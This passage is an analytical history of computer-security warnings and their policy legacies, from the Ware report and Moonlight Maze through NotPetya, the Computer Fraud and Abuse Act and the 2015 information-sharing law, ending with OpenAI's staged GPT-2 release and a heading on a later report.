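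Ware asked the Pentagon to circulate the findings of *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (Ware, 1970) to other agencies and to industry, because he expected the problem to spread beyond the military. Officials instead marked the report Confidential. They conceded on its first page that a well-stocked technical library would hold the same information, but they feared that readers would take the report for official policy because government representatives had helped to write it. In a foreword added in 1979, Ware explains that civilian agencies and industry generally had no access to it. The report was declassified in October 1975, and RAND reissued it for the public in 1979.

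*Security Controls for Computer Systems* did influence the military. When Ware announced an online edition in 2000, he credited the report with launching computer security in the Defense Department. But most computers were soon outside the military, where its advice went largely unused.

Secrecy was only part of the reason. Ware had already made the main point in a paper at a public conference in April 1967, but his warnings went unheeded for decades, according to Kaplan's *'WarGames' and Cybersecurity's Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (2016). In 1967, ARPA was planning the ARPANET, which grew into the Internet. In The Long + Short's *Going dark* (2016), Kaplan recalls asking ARPA's former director about Ware's paper. The director's team had begged him not to impose a security requirement, which they compared to making the Wright brothers' first plane carry 20 passengers for 50 miles. They thought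 the Russians were decades away from exploiting the network. That forecast was optimistic, since by the late 1980s German hackers were selling files from American military computers to the KGB.

### Leaving security out of the Internet

In *Cybersecurity governance*, a study of the Internet's early history, Fidler (2017) disputes the common claim that the network's designers forgot about security. The Defense Department researched networks separately from ways to protect them, and it restricted the protective technology to military networks. Fidler therefore calls the technology's absence from the early Internet "not an oversight, but a necessary compromise".

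According to Fidler in Xconomy's *What ARPANET's History Can Teach Us About Cybersecurity* (2019), engineers began designing an encrypted network for military and intelligence users in 1973 and had it working by 1976, and the military moved its own computers off the ARPANET in 1983 because the network's growth had become a risk. In *Security issues are not discussed in this memo*, a 2026 exchange on an Internet history mailing list, a veteran of that work recalls how interested the intelligence agencies were in secure networking. Its title is a sentence that engineers put in many early Internet specifications.

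Vint Cerf, who helped design the Internet's basic protocols, has described the decision more simply. In an interview quoted in KnowBe4's *The internet's 'father' says it was born with two big flaws*, he said he had worked on the project for five years and wanted to get it built and tested. Adding encryption would have delayed him, and he believed others could add it later. KnowBe4, a security company, also blames the National Security Agency for resisting the encryption of the protocols in 1978.

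David Crocker, another early network engineer, says it is "silly" to think anyone could have solved these problems 30 or 40 years ago, because nobody can solve them now (CTVotersCount's *Net of Insecurity*). Crocker is right that nobody could have solved the whole problem, and Ware's task force had said much the same about open systems. But the military had a working encrypted network by 1976, so part of the problem was solvable for people willing to spend more money and accept a slower network.

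The compromise was reasonable for a small network of researchers who mostly knew one another. Alex McKenzie, who helped build the ARPANET, told Xconomy that his team thought of it as a prototype that a better network would replace. The replacement never came, and although the Morris worm showed in 1988 that users could no longer trust one another, the network opened to business in the early 1990s on much the same terms. Nobody was responsible for reviewing whether the compromise still made sense.

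### Moonlight Maze

In 1998, the year that Solar Sunrise turned out to be the work of teenagers, investigators found a much quieter set of intrusions, which the FBI called Moonlight Maze. Somebody had been copying files from the Defense Department, NASA, the Energy Department, universities and contractors since 1996. Michael Vatis, who headed the FBI's infrastructure center, told senators in October 1999 that the intruders appeared to be in Russia and had taken unclassified but sensitive information about defence research.

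Pentagon testers had already shown that the Pentagon missed nearly all break-ins, so a patient intruder could expect to go unseen, but few administrators had acted on that finding. Officials then kept Moonlight Maze secret for months, while the public debate was about blackouts and electronic Pearl Harbors. When John Hamre briefed members of Congress in a closed session in 1999, he reportedly told them that the country was in the middle of a cyber war. The intruders were stealing documents and not destroying anything, so calling it a war exaggerated the kind of danger, even though officials had underrated the threat of ordinary espionage.

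Nobody has published a credible estimate of the cost. Officials compared the stolen material to a stack of paper taller than the Washington Monument, which does not show what the material was worth. The Pentagon ordered staff to change their passwords, bought monitoring equipment and routed its traffic through fewer gateways. American investigators flew to Moscow in April 1999, but the Russians soon stopped cooperating, and prosecutors charged nobody.

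In March 2000 the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee opened another hearing by recalling the "systemic failures" in government systems that it had exposed earlier, according to the transcript on the National Security Archive's site. In 2017 researchers from King's College London and the security company Kaspersky examined logs that a British administrator had kept since 1998. They found code resembling a tool that Turla, a Russian espionage group, was still using more than a decade later. The match suggests, but doesn't prove, that the same people were involved and that the spies caught in 1998 had kept operating.

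### Seven hackers before the Senate

On 19 May 1998, seven members of L0pht, a Boston hacker group, testified to the same committee under names such as Mudge and Space Rogue. The chairman, Fred Thompson, asked whether they could make the Internet unusable for the whole country within 30 minutes. Mudge said one of them could do it "with just a few packets", by stopping the big long-distance networks from exchanging traffic.

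Reporters repeated this claim, and it was the weakest part of the testimony. CBS News' *Hackers*, an Associated Press report, quotes Scott Bradner of the Internet Society as replying that the large carriers also had private links that nobody could reach from public networks. He said a traffic jam in Cleveland doesn't mean trouble in Toledo. The Senate Governmental Affairs Committee's hearing summary, *Weak Computer Security in the Government* (1998), states that nothing had been done about the flaw. But in Decipher's oral history *Thirty Minutes or Less* (2025), Space Rogue recalls that L0pht had told the vendors and they had already patched it.

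The Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which networks use to tell one another which addresses they can reach, had a real weakness. Networks generally accepted these announcements without verifying them, and in April 1997 a small American provider accidentally misdirected traffic across much of the Internet for several hours. A patch to one company's routers could not fix this weakness. L0pht's Weld Pond told Decipher that engineers produced a secure version of BGP a few years after the hearing and that nobody adopted it. Many operators have since adopted a narrower check on which network may announce an address.

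L0pht's less exciting claim, that software companies sold insecure products because they were not liable for the consequences, held up much better. Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, also made this claim to the senators. Neumann (1998) wrote in *Computer-Related Infrastructure Risks for Federal Agencies* that his testimony from two years earlier was "still surprisingly relevant". The National Security Archive (2019) reviewed the hearing two decades later and found that the Y2K problem had gone but that manufacturers were still unwilling to build in security, now in household devices connected to the Internet.

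Thompson promised at the hearing to do something. Seventeen years later, he told Timberg, for *A disaster foretold* (2015), that the problem was very difficult and offered "no immediate political payoff for anyone". The cost of the delay is impossible to separate from the cost of insecure software in general. Timberg cites an estimate that the ILOVEYOU worm of 2000 cost more than $20 billion, but such figures have the same faults as the loss surveys of that period.

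### Two blackouts in Ukraine

On 23 December 2015 intruders took control of systems at three Ukrainian electricity distributors. At one of them, an operator watched the cursor move by itself and open circuit breakers. About 225,000 customers lost power for between one and six hours. The intruders had got in months earlier through infected email attachments. They then stole passwords and used the companies' own remote-access tools. They also wrecked the devices that linked substations to the control rooms, so engineers had to drive out and close the breakers by hand.

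Just before midnight on 17 December 2016, a program opened breakers at a transmission station near Kyiv and cut off about a fifth of the city's supply for roughly an hour. This time nobody had to operate the controls by hand, because the program sent commands in the protocols that grid equipment uses. Analysts at the security company Dragos later concluded that its makers had also tried, and failed, to disable protective relays so that equipment would be damaged when engineers restored the power.

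The US Department of Homeland Security warned in October 2014 that intruders were using BlackEnergy, the malicious software later found at the Ukrainian electricity distributors, against industrial control systems. The distributors still let staff connect from outside with only a password. Western governments treated the attacks largely as Ukraine's problem and imposed no penalty for them at the time.

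After the attacks, sceptics of cyber-doom could no longer say that hackers had never caused a blackout. But the first attack cut off only about 0.015 per cent of Ukraine's daily electricity consumption, and nobody is known to have died, whereas the doom scenarios described thousands of deaths within minutes. Ukraine's defences improved. In April 2022 its engineers, with help from the security company ESET, found and stopped an updated version of the 2016 program, but the same Russian unit caused another outage that October.

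### NotPetya

That unit, part of Russian military intelligence, had meanwhile caused far more damage by attacking accounting software. Many Ukrainian firms filed their taxes with a program called M.E.Doc. The attackers broke into the small company that made it and, on 27 June 2017, used its update system to deliver a worm. NotPetya demanded a ransom, but it had no working way to restore the files, so its purpose was destruction. It spread from one machine to another in two ways:

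- It used EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in Windows that the NSA had written and an anonymous group had published in April 2017.
- It collected passwords from the memory of an infected computer and used them to log in to others, including those with the latest repairs.

The NSA had reportedly used the flaw for more than five years before it told Microsoft. Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017, and in May another worm, WannaCry, used the same exploit and disrupted British hospitals. Windows users therefore had more than three months' notice before NotPetya, and had already seen the damage the exploit could do. The head of Ukraine's cyber police said that antivirus firms had repeatedly warned M.E.Doc's maker about its security. *Wired*'s Andy Greenberg reported in 2018 that managers at the Danish shipping company Maersk had approved and budgeted for a network redesign in 2016, but that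 it was not among the targets that determined senior IT executives' bonuses and nobody carried it out.

Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs. It recovered its central directory of users and machines only because a power cut in Ghana had disconnected one copy before the worm arrived.

The total damage is usually put at $10 billion, a figure that Tom Bossert, a former White House adviser, confirmed to Greenberg as the government's estimate. The six largest company losses on Greenberg's list, led by the drug maker Merck's $870 million, add up to about $2.3 billion. The rest is an estimate of what thousands of other victims lost, and the government has not published its calculation. Still, the documented losses are well above any verifiable loss from the earlier scares.

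In February 2018 Britain and the United States blamed the Russian military for NotPetya. The White House had by then published its rules for when agencies should tell manufacturers about a security flaw. In 2020 American prosecutors charged six Russian military officers over NotPetya and the blackouts. Merck's insurers argued that its loss was due to an act of war, but they settled after the New Jersey courts sided with Merck. The insurance market Lloyd's now requires policies to exclude some attacks by states. No one can know whether a stronger response to the blackouts would have prevented NotPetya, but the attackers had no reason to expect one.

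### Why the warnings failed

The people who could have prevented these losses mostly didn't pay for them. M.E.Doc's maker could not have covered Merck's losses. A former manager told Timberg that Microsoft employees in the 1990s earned stock by getting features out on time. L0pht's members recalled that when they reported a flaw, companies often asked whether anybody else knew. Microsoft changed once large customers threatened to leave. In January 2002 Bill Gates made security the company's highest priority, and Microsoft pulled thousands of engineers off other work. The results took until 2006 or later to show, and attackers moved on to other companies' software.

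In the 1990s, some White House aides proposed compulsory standards for critical industries. Companies and economic advisers objected that the standards would slow research, Kaplan said in an interview. He added that a power utility has little incentive to act, because cleaning up after an attack costs little more than prevention, which might not work anyway. That comparison excludes customers' losses from a blackout.

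Buyers couldn't reward better products because they couldn't recognise them. Windows accepted 14-character passwords but stored them as two separate halves of seven. If a password uses only the 26 letters, guessing all 14 characters together takes up to 26<sup>14</sup> attempts, about 65 billion billion. Guessing the halves separately takes at most 2 × 26<sup>7</sup> attempts, about 16 billion, which is four billion times fewer. L0pht found the flaw by reverse-engineering the system, but a customer comparing products would have seen only that Windows allowed long passwords.

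Secrecy made the understatement worse, as victims feared for their reputations and the Pentagon kept Moonlight Maze to itself. Kaplan says that when Microsoft submitted an early version of Windows to the NSA for vetting, the agency found 1,500 weak points and helped to repair most of them, but left a few open for its own use against foreign governments. L0pht's members also went quiet when they joined the security company @Stake, whose clients, including Microsoft, demanded nondisclosure agreements. But publishing flaws has risks too, because L0pht's alerts reached criminals before companies could issue repairs.

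Finally, theft and neglect rarely cause a single memorable disaster. Neumann told the Senate committee that it might take "a Chernobyl-scale event" to make people act. Weld Pond, whose real name is Chris Wysopal, compared the Internet to wooden cities before their great fires. Timberg points out that Chicago officials made real changes only after a second fire in 1874, three years after the fire of 1871.

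### Did catastrophe stories crowd out ordinary dangers?

Lawson (2026), a critic of cyber-doom scenarios, argues in *The 9/11 Lesson for AI* that American officials missed the September 11 plot partly because they were busy imagining exotic attacks with computers, germs and chemicals. He disagrees with the official commission on the attacks, which blamed a "failure of imagination", and argues that officials' imaginations were too active. He worked on a database of chemical and biological incidents in 1999 and knew that Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway, had failed to make biological weapons work. Albergotti (2026), in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, similarly argues that believing the most extreme warnings about AI means missing economic and social disruption.

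Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, draws the opposite lesson in the Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026). She thinks the signs were there in 2001 and nobody put them together. Her other examples are the *Challenger* shuttle, the 2008 financial crisis and Fukushima. In every case a disaster followed the warnings, so an official can't learn from these examples how many similar warnings led to nothing.

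Lawson's claim needs evidence that scarce resources went to the exotic threats and would otherwise have been used against al-Qaeda. Budgets are one place to look. In January 1999 Bill Clinton proposed about $10 billion for fighting terrorism and related threats, including about $1.4 billion for defending against chemical and biological attacks and $1.46 billion for protecting critical systems. Those were large sums for dangers that had killed few people, but more than 70 per cent of the money was for other things. The FBI's infrastructure center was a tiny part of a bureau with more than 11,000 agents in 1999.

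Attention is harder to measure, and the best-documented case is evidence against Lawson's argument. Richard Clarke, who had warned of an electronic Pearl Harbor, was also the White House official who pressed hardest for action against al-Qaeda. He told the 9/11 Commission that he was already frustrated by how little his superiors were doing about al-Qaeda when he asked to move to a cybersecurity job in the spring or early summer of 2001, so the neglect came before the move.

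The known mistakes also had more direct causes. The CIA was slow to tell the FBI that two al-Qaeda operatives had entered the country, and FBI headquarters did not act on an agent's memo about flight schools in Arizona. Lawson's case would be much stronger if personnel records showed that the analysts who should have handled these leads had been reassigned to computer or germ attacks, or if minutes showed that senior officials had dropped al-Qaeda from an agenda to discuss those threats. It would be weaker if the same offices had handled both subjects without losing staff. A rival explanation, which does not depend on fear of exotic technology, is that officials were preoccupied with hostile states such as Iraq.

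Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested the psychological part of the argument by showing more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain different kinds of news about AI. Reading about existential risks made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. This is good evidence about the public in the short term, but little evidence about a committee with time for one hearing, where a dramatic subject can displace a dull one.

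The L0pht hearing supports a more modest version of Lawson's claim. The thirty-minute boast reached late-night television and became a question in Trivial Pursuit, while the point about liability got little attention and led to no law. But the boast may also be why anyone covered the hearing. Comparing this hearing with the Senate committee's two later ones that year, which had no such boast, would help show whether the drama distracted from the duller warnings or brought them what little attention they got.

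## Why laws and agencies outlasted the scares

L0pht's complaint about liability led to no law, partly because getting any law through Congress is hard. The same difficulty protects existing laws, since a committee chair, either chamber or the president can stop a bill. Congress usually does nothing, so a law without an end date stays in force, and its supporters never have to show that the danger behind it was as large as people said.

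### How a measure lasts

The economic historian Robert Higgs described the general pattern in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a history of American government through wars and depressions. In an emergency, a government takes on new powers, staff and spending. Afterwards it gives up some of them, but it doesn't shrink to the size it would have been without the emergency. This is the ratchet effect. Higgs thought public opinion was part of the cause, because people get used to a new power after living with it for a few years.

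Higgs compares what happened after a crisis with what would have happened without it, so a law's survival isn't enough to show a ratchet. Congress had been looking at computer crime for a decade before 1984 and would probably have passed some law against it without the 414s. Better evidence would be how far the law later expanded and whether Congress ever narrowed it.

Economists applied the idea of path dependence to technology before political scientists took it up. An early choice becomes harder to reverse as other people build on it, so an arrangement can survive even when nobody would choose it today. The export-grade encryption that lingered on websites is one example. Laws become entrenched in a similar way as prosecutors learn to charge people under them, judges' rulings accumulate, and companies write employment contracts and login notices to match.

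Broad wording helps a measure last because officials can apply it to problems its drafters never considered, as the FCC did when it extended the 1994 wiretap law to broadband. An organisation with staff can also find new work, as CERT did once other teams were handling most emergencies. The Y2K bodies, by contrast, had a single task and a fixed deadline, and most closed within three months of it. A measure is also more likely to last if its burden is spread across many people. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a small group with a lot at stake organises more easily than a large one whose members each lose a little.

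### The raids of 1990

On 15 January 1990 a fault in AT&T's software caused much of its long-distance network to fail for about nine hours. Investigators were already pursuing a group of hackers called the Legion of Doom, and Bruce Sterling's history *The Hacker Crackdown* (1992) describes how the crash fed suspicion that hackers could bring down the phone system.

One of the group, Robert Riggs, had broken into a computer at the telephone company BellSouth and copied a document about running the 911 emergency service. He passed it to Craig Neidorf, a student at the University of Missouri who co-edited an electronic newsletter called *Phrack*. In February 1989, Neidorf published a shortened version that was mostly about which offices did what.

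Federal prosecutors in Chicago charged Neidorf with wire fraud and with moving stolen property across state lines. The second offence required property worth at least $5,000, so the document needed a price. BellSouth's figure was $79,449, and Sterling's book itemises it:

| What BellSouth counted | Amount |
|---|---|
| A writer and a project manager, 200 hours each | $13,200 |
| Typing, formatting, editing, printing, mailing and indexing | $3,899 |
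| A workstation, a terminal and a printer | $37,850 |
| Software | $24,500 |
| **Total** | **$79,449** |

Equipment and software made up 78 per cent of the total, and BellSouth still had all of it, along with the document, after Riggs copied the file. At the trial in July 1990 the defence showed that Bellcore, the telephone companies' joint research firm, sold more detailed material on the same subject to any caller, in one case for $13. The prosecutors dropped the case within days. Neidorf's legal bills came to about $100,000.

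The crime was real, and Riggs and two others pleaded guilty to breaking into BellSouth and went to prison. But BellSouth had estimated its own loss, as companies did in the cybercrime surveys, and nobody outside the company checked the figure until a student was on trial.

The searches reached people with even less connection to the break-in. On 1 March 1990 the Secret Service raided Steve Jackson Games, a publisher of role-playing games in Austin, Texas, because an employee ran a bulletin board that had carried *Phrack*. Agents took computers and the draft of a game about futuristic hackers. The company laid off nearly half its staff, and prosecutors charged nobody there. In May, Operation Sundevil, which targeted credit card and telephone fraud, seized about 40 computers and 23,000 floppy disks in more than a dozen cities, with only a handful of arrests.

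That spring an FBI agent also visited John Perry Barlow, a Wyoming rancher who wrote lyrics for the Grateful Dead, to ask about stolen Apple software. Barlow had to explain the technology before they could discuss whether he had done anything wrong. He wrote about the visit online, and Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, got in touch. The FBI had visited Kapor too. In July 1990 the two men announced the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF). It supported Neidorf's defence and backed a lawsuit by Steve Jackson Games, which in 1993 won about $50,000 in damages from the Secret Service, plus legal costs.

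EFF is also a policy legacy, though it opposes the others. It gave scattered computer users permanent representation, which Olson's argument suggests they would otherwise have lacked. Because it depends on donors who worry about the laws it fights, its claims about those laws need the same checking as a security vendor's claims about a virus.

### Five amendments to the computer crime law

The Electronic Frontier Foundation had little success influencing Congress on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. Congress amended the act in 1994, 1996, 2001, 2002 and 2008 and broadened it each time, according to *CFAA Background*, a history by the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers.

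The 1994 amendments to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act closed a gap in the 1986 law by covering employees who logged in legitimately and then damaged files. They also let victims sue, and the law firm Fleeson notes that companies could use this against former employees they suspected of taking information to a competitor.

The largest change came in 1996, when "protected computer" replaced "Federal interest computer". In *Shooting the Messenger*, Pfefferkorn (2022) explains that the new term covers any device that can connect to the Internet. The least demanding offence now has three elements:

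- the person intentionally enters a computer without authorisation, or exceeds the authorisation they have;
- the person obtains information, and merely viewing it is enough;
- the computer is a protected one.

The offence requires no harm. A teenager who looked around a private company's computer without damaging anything or defrauding anyone would not have broken the federal law in 1986, but would have in 1996.

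In 2001 Congress finally defined "loss" as any reasonable cost to a victim, including the cost of responding to the offence and restoring the system. This settled the old question of whether victims could count staff time, in their favour. Fifty hours of an employee's time at $100 an hour now meets the $5,000 minimum that most civil suits require.

Each amendment was part of a larger bill. The 1994 changes were in a general crime bill, and the 1996 changes accompanied a law on economic espionage. The treatise chapter *§ 7.05 The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (18 U.S.C. § 1030)* (2020) traces the later ones to the Patriot Act, a law on identity theft, and the law that created the Department of Homeland Security. The amendments of 2001 and 2002 fit Higgs's pattern best, since Congress passed them in the aftermath of the September 11 attacks, which involved no computer break-in.

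The wider law has caught serious criminals as well as harmless ones. Prosecutors used it in 2020 to charge the Russian officers behind NotPetya.

### Lori Drew and Aaron Swartz

In 2006 Lori Drew, a Missouri woman, helped set up a MySpace profile for a fictitious teenage boy and used it to befriend a 13-year-old neighbour, Megan Meier. Megan killed herself after the "boy" turned on her. State prosecutors found no law to charge Drew under. Federal prosecutors in Los Angeles, where MySpace had its servers, charged her under the 1986 Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. They argued that MySpace's terms of service required truthful information, so anyone using a false profile was accessing its servers without authorisation.

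A jury convicted Drew of misdemeanours in 2008, and the judge threw out the verdict the next year. He wrote that the prosecutors' reading would make the provision "an overwhelmingly overbroad enactment", a phrase Pfefferkorn quotes. Under that reading, anyone who lied about their age on a dating site would have been a criminal.

Aaron Swartz, a programmer who campaigned for free access to research, used MIT's network in 2010 and 2011 to download about 4.8 million articles from JSTOR, a subscription archive. When administrators blocked his laptop, he changed its network address. JSTOR settled with him and did not want a prosecution, but federal prosecutors continued. By September 2012 he faced 13 felony counts, most of them under the 1986 act, with a combined maximum of 50 years in prison. Prosecutors offered to recommend about six months if he pleaded guilty to all the counts. He refused,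 and killed himself in January 2013, before the trial.

The difference between six months and fifty years helps explain why the act's vague terms survived so long. Most defendants facing such a choice plead guilty, which gives judges little occasion to test the prosecutors' reading of the law.

Representative Zoe Lofgren introduced "Aaron's Law" in 2013 to limit the act to people who bypass a technical barrier. It would have protected Drew but might not have protected Swartz, who had evaded a block. The bill did not pass, and EFF's *Rebooting the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (2025) attributes this partly to the Justice Department and the large technology companies being unwilling to support reform. EFF is a critic of the act, but its explanation is plausible because the department prosecutes under the act and the companies sue under it.

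### Van Buren and the 2022 policy

The Supreme Court first interpreted the act in 2021. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken about $5,000 to look up a licence plate in a police database for a man who was working with the FBI. Van Buren was allowed to use the database, but only for police work. The court ruled by six votes to three that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because the phrase covers getting into files, folders or databases that are off limits to the user, not misusing information the user is entitled to see. The 1984 subcommittee had called insiders the greatest threat, but the ruling meant that the act no longer covered many dishonest insiders, though other laws still did.

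People who study the ruling disagree about how much it settled. Pfefferkorn's earlier Brookings article, *America's anti-hacking laws pose a risk to national security* (2021), concluded that breaking a website's terms of service is not a crime under the act. EFF is more cautious because the court left open whether a written rule, as opposed to a password, can put part of a computer off limits. That caution seems right. A federal appeals court decided in 2022 that copying data from a public website probably doesn't violate the act, but its decision still lets the owner of a site that isn't fully public use the act against someone the owner has personally told to stay out.

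In May 2022 the Justice Department announced that it would not prosecute people engaged "solely" in good-faith security research. EFF (2022) pointed out that "solely" might exclude researchers who also get paid or give a conference talk about a flaw they found. The policy doesn't bind the courts, a later administration can withdraw it, and it has no effect on state laws or civil suits.

Pfefferkorn argues that civil suits are now the main risk for researchers. A company that finds a flaw in its own product pays for the repair, but if an outsider reports the flaw, the company can count the repair as a "loss" and sue the outsider once it has spent $5,000. She cites a comparison with someone who walks through a doorway with no lock, warns the owner, and then has to pay for the lock. She would exclude repair costs from the $5,000 threshold and make companies that sue without meeting it pay the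 other side's legal fees.

Companies can deter security researchers with legal threats even when they don't sue. Voatz, which makes a mobile voting app, once referred a student to state authorities over unflattering research. After the Van Buren ruling, it told researchers that they could still face prosecution "even if your purpose is noble".

New parties also keep invoking the act. Amazon used it to try to shut down Perplexity's Comet, a web browser with an AI agent that can shop for its user. A federal appeals court read the act narrowly and rejected the attempt in August 2026, according to *Appeals Court Agrees with EFF that Building a Web Browser Doesn't Violate the CFAA* by EFF's Andrew Crocker (2026). The court left the ruling in place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

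### Research that nobody publishes

For years the evidence that the act discouraged useful research was mostly anecdotal. For *Sticking their heads out above the parapets*, Park and Thomas (2026) interviewed 36 researchers in Britain and the United States who had run into legal risk, and eight lawyers and other professionals who help such researchers. The interviews ran from November 2024 to January 2026, totaled 54 hours, and covered 130 projects and incidents over more than three decades.

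*The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026) describes researchers who said they had abandoned projects, withheld findings and avoided whole subjects. Some kept vulnerabilities secret for fear of the legal consequences, which made them targets for theft and bribery. One said a stranger had offered a large sum for their collection of vulnerabilities and their silence. The researcher refused, but admitted to having considered it.

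Researchers mentioned contract law most often, because testing a system often breaks its terms of service. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 came second, followed by copyright law's restrictions on breaking digital locks. Narrowing the 1986 act would therefore remove only part of researchers' legal risk.

The study selected all 36 researchers because they had experienced legal risk, so it cannot show how many researchers give up. *Above the Parapets* (2026), a summary from disclose.io, a group that campaigns for researchers' legal protection, claims that this stockpiling is happening "at scale", which is more than 36 interviews can establish. For *Under Pressure* (2026), Doe and Whittaker ran a pilot survey of journalists and security researchers. Half had received at least one legal threat, but most of those did not retract or change their work. This is compatible with Park and Thomas's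 findings, because the survey asked what people did after a threat, while much of what Park and Thomas describe happened before anyone had made one.

The act has lasted partly because the harm it does is hard to see. Prosecutors can list convictions, but there is no record of the projects researchers abandon for fear of prosecution, and users of a faulty product don't know that a researcher found the flaw and decided not to report it. A count of the withheld flaws that criminals later found for themselves would help show the harm, but researchers who fear prosecution are unlikely to disclose what they withheld.

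### A law with an end date

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 has a sunset clause, so it expires on a set date unless Congress renews it. The act protects companies from lawsuits, including antitrust suits, when they share signs of an attack with the government or one another. It legally protected the kind of exchange that industry sharing centres had been running since 1999. The act has the same initials as the agency CISA, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) warns against confusing it with the 2018 law that created the agency.

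The act's first ten years ended in 2025, and Congress has since kept it going in short stretches:

- On 30 September 2025 it expired, just before a government shutdown began.
- On 12 November 2025 the law that ended the shutdown revived it until 30 January 2026, as Cybersecurity Dive (2025) reported.
- On 3 February 2026, four days after it had lapsed again, a spending law renewed it until 30 September. The law firm Wiley's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) notes that this renewal was backdated to the original expiry.
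- In September 2026 a stopgap funding law moved the date to 11 December, as DiMolfetta (2026) described in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*.

In early December 2026 the act was therefore in force but due to expire within days. Congress was discussing another stopgap that would last until February or March (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*), and the act could again be part of it. Thirty-five business groups want the act renewed for ten more years (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). The House version of the annual defence bill includes that renewal, but the Senate version does not. The groups now have a new argument for keeping the law, and it may well be true. They say AI makes the law more urgent because it shortens the time between the discovery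 of a flaw and an attack.

Almost nobody objects to the act itself, but Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee, is holding up its renewal. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Paul wants any long renewal to include an amendment that would stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. The amendment has little to do with sharing attack data. The 1986 act stays in force unless Congress changes it, so a few opponents of reform can block it. A law with a sunset clause lapses unless Congress renews it, so one senator can block renewal and ask for something else in return.

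The clause has prompted some review. A House committee unanimously approved a version with selected changes, and Michael Daniel, who runs the Cyber Threat Alliance, an association for sharing such data, wants new definitions that would cover attacks on AI models. But none of these changes has become law, and Congress has extended the old text each time as part of a bill on another subject.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) observes that companies can't easily plan around a law that keeps lapsing. During the first lapse, officials and executives feared that the government was receiving less information. A year later Daniel told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change" in sharing, although uncertainty about the law had possibly discouraged new organisations from starting, and the fight over it had distracted people from other cybersecurity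 policy. If he is right, either the warnings were somewhat overstated or companies kept sharing because they expected Congress to restore the law.

Unlike a permanent law, a law that lapses could in principle allow researchers to measure how much it matters. They could compare the number of reports companies sent before, during and after the six weeks without protection. But the government was shut down for the same six weeks, so a fall in reports might be due to absent officials as much as to companies' legal concerns.

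The Patriot Act of 2001 set end dates for many of its surveillance powers but made its changes to the computer crime law permanent. In 2006 Congress made 14 of the 16 expiring provisions permanent, which suggests that an end date often changes little. One of the two that stayed temporary was the power behind the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' telephone records, which Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. When that power came up for renewal in 2015, Congress ended the bulk collection, and in 2020 it let the power lapse. The deadline mattered because by then the public had evidence of how the government used the power, and enough members of Congress wanted a specific change.

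### The legacies in December 2026

Some of the measures survive only through their successors.

| Legacy | Origin | Still operating? |
|---|---|---|
| Reagan's computer security directive (1984) | Soviet interception, and perhaps *WarGames* | Replaced in 1990; the NSA still leads on systems that hold classified information |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (1986) | Teenage hackers and older worries about computer crime | Yes, and much wider |
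| Computer Security Act (1987) | Dispute over the NSA's role in civilian systems | Replaced in 2002; NIST still writes civilian standards |
| CERT (1988) | Morris worm | Yes, now mainly for vulnerabilities |
| Electronic Frontier Foundation (1990) | Raids on hackers | Yes |
| Limits on exported encryption (1990s) | Fear of losing foreign intelligence | Mostly lifted by 2000; weak settings remained on servers in 2015 |
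| Wiretap law, CALEA (1994) | Digital and mobile telephones | Yes, extended to broadband |
| Y2K bodies (1998–99) | Date bug | No, closed in 2000 |
| Industry sharing centres (from 1999) | Fear of attacks on infrastructure | Yes |
| US Cyber Command (2010) | Eligible Receiver and the 2008 breach of classified networks | Yes |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act (2015) | Companies' fear of lawsuits over sharing attack data | Yes, until 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it |

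## Warnings about frontier AI, from GPT-2 to Mythos

Business groups that want Congress to renew the 2015 information sharing act argue that AI has made renewal more urgent. Much of the evidence comes from the companies that build frontier models. They know the most about what the models can do, and they profit when people think the models are powerful. John McAfee was in a similar position in 1992, but anyone with an infected disk could study the Michelangelo virus. AI companies decide who can use the models they warn about, which makes their claims harder to check.

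### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, then a nonprofit research laboratory, announced GPT-2, a program that wrote passable paragraphs of English, but declined to release it. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the misuses OpenAI feared, including misleading news articles, impersonation, spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords). OpenAI instead published a version about 8 per cent of the size, according to MIT Technology Review.

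OpenAI's warning was restrained. The company called its decision an experiment, admitted it might be wrong, and expected others to be able to copy the model. *How to Share Dangerous AI*, a newsletter article from that summer, reports that OpenAI knew of five groups that had replicated the model, and that two graduate students with no background in language modelling had also done so.

OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages, ending with the full model in November 2019. It reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" in *GPT-2 1.5B release*, though outside researchers had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. Readers rated the credibility of the full model's text 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next-largest version, so withholding the full model gave little protection.

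The preparedness paradox is a weak defence of the GPT-2 warning, because the copies made by others did no known harm either. The caution also delayed researchers' access to the full model by nine months. But the fear was more premature than foolish. By 2025, when much better models were available, volunteers who maintain free software were receiving large numbers of bogus bug reports written by AI.

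### The espionage report of November 2025

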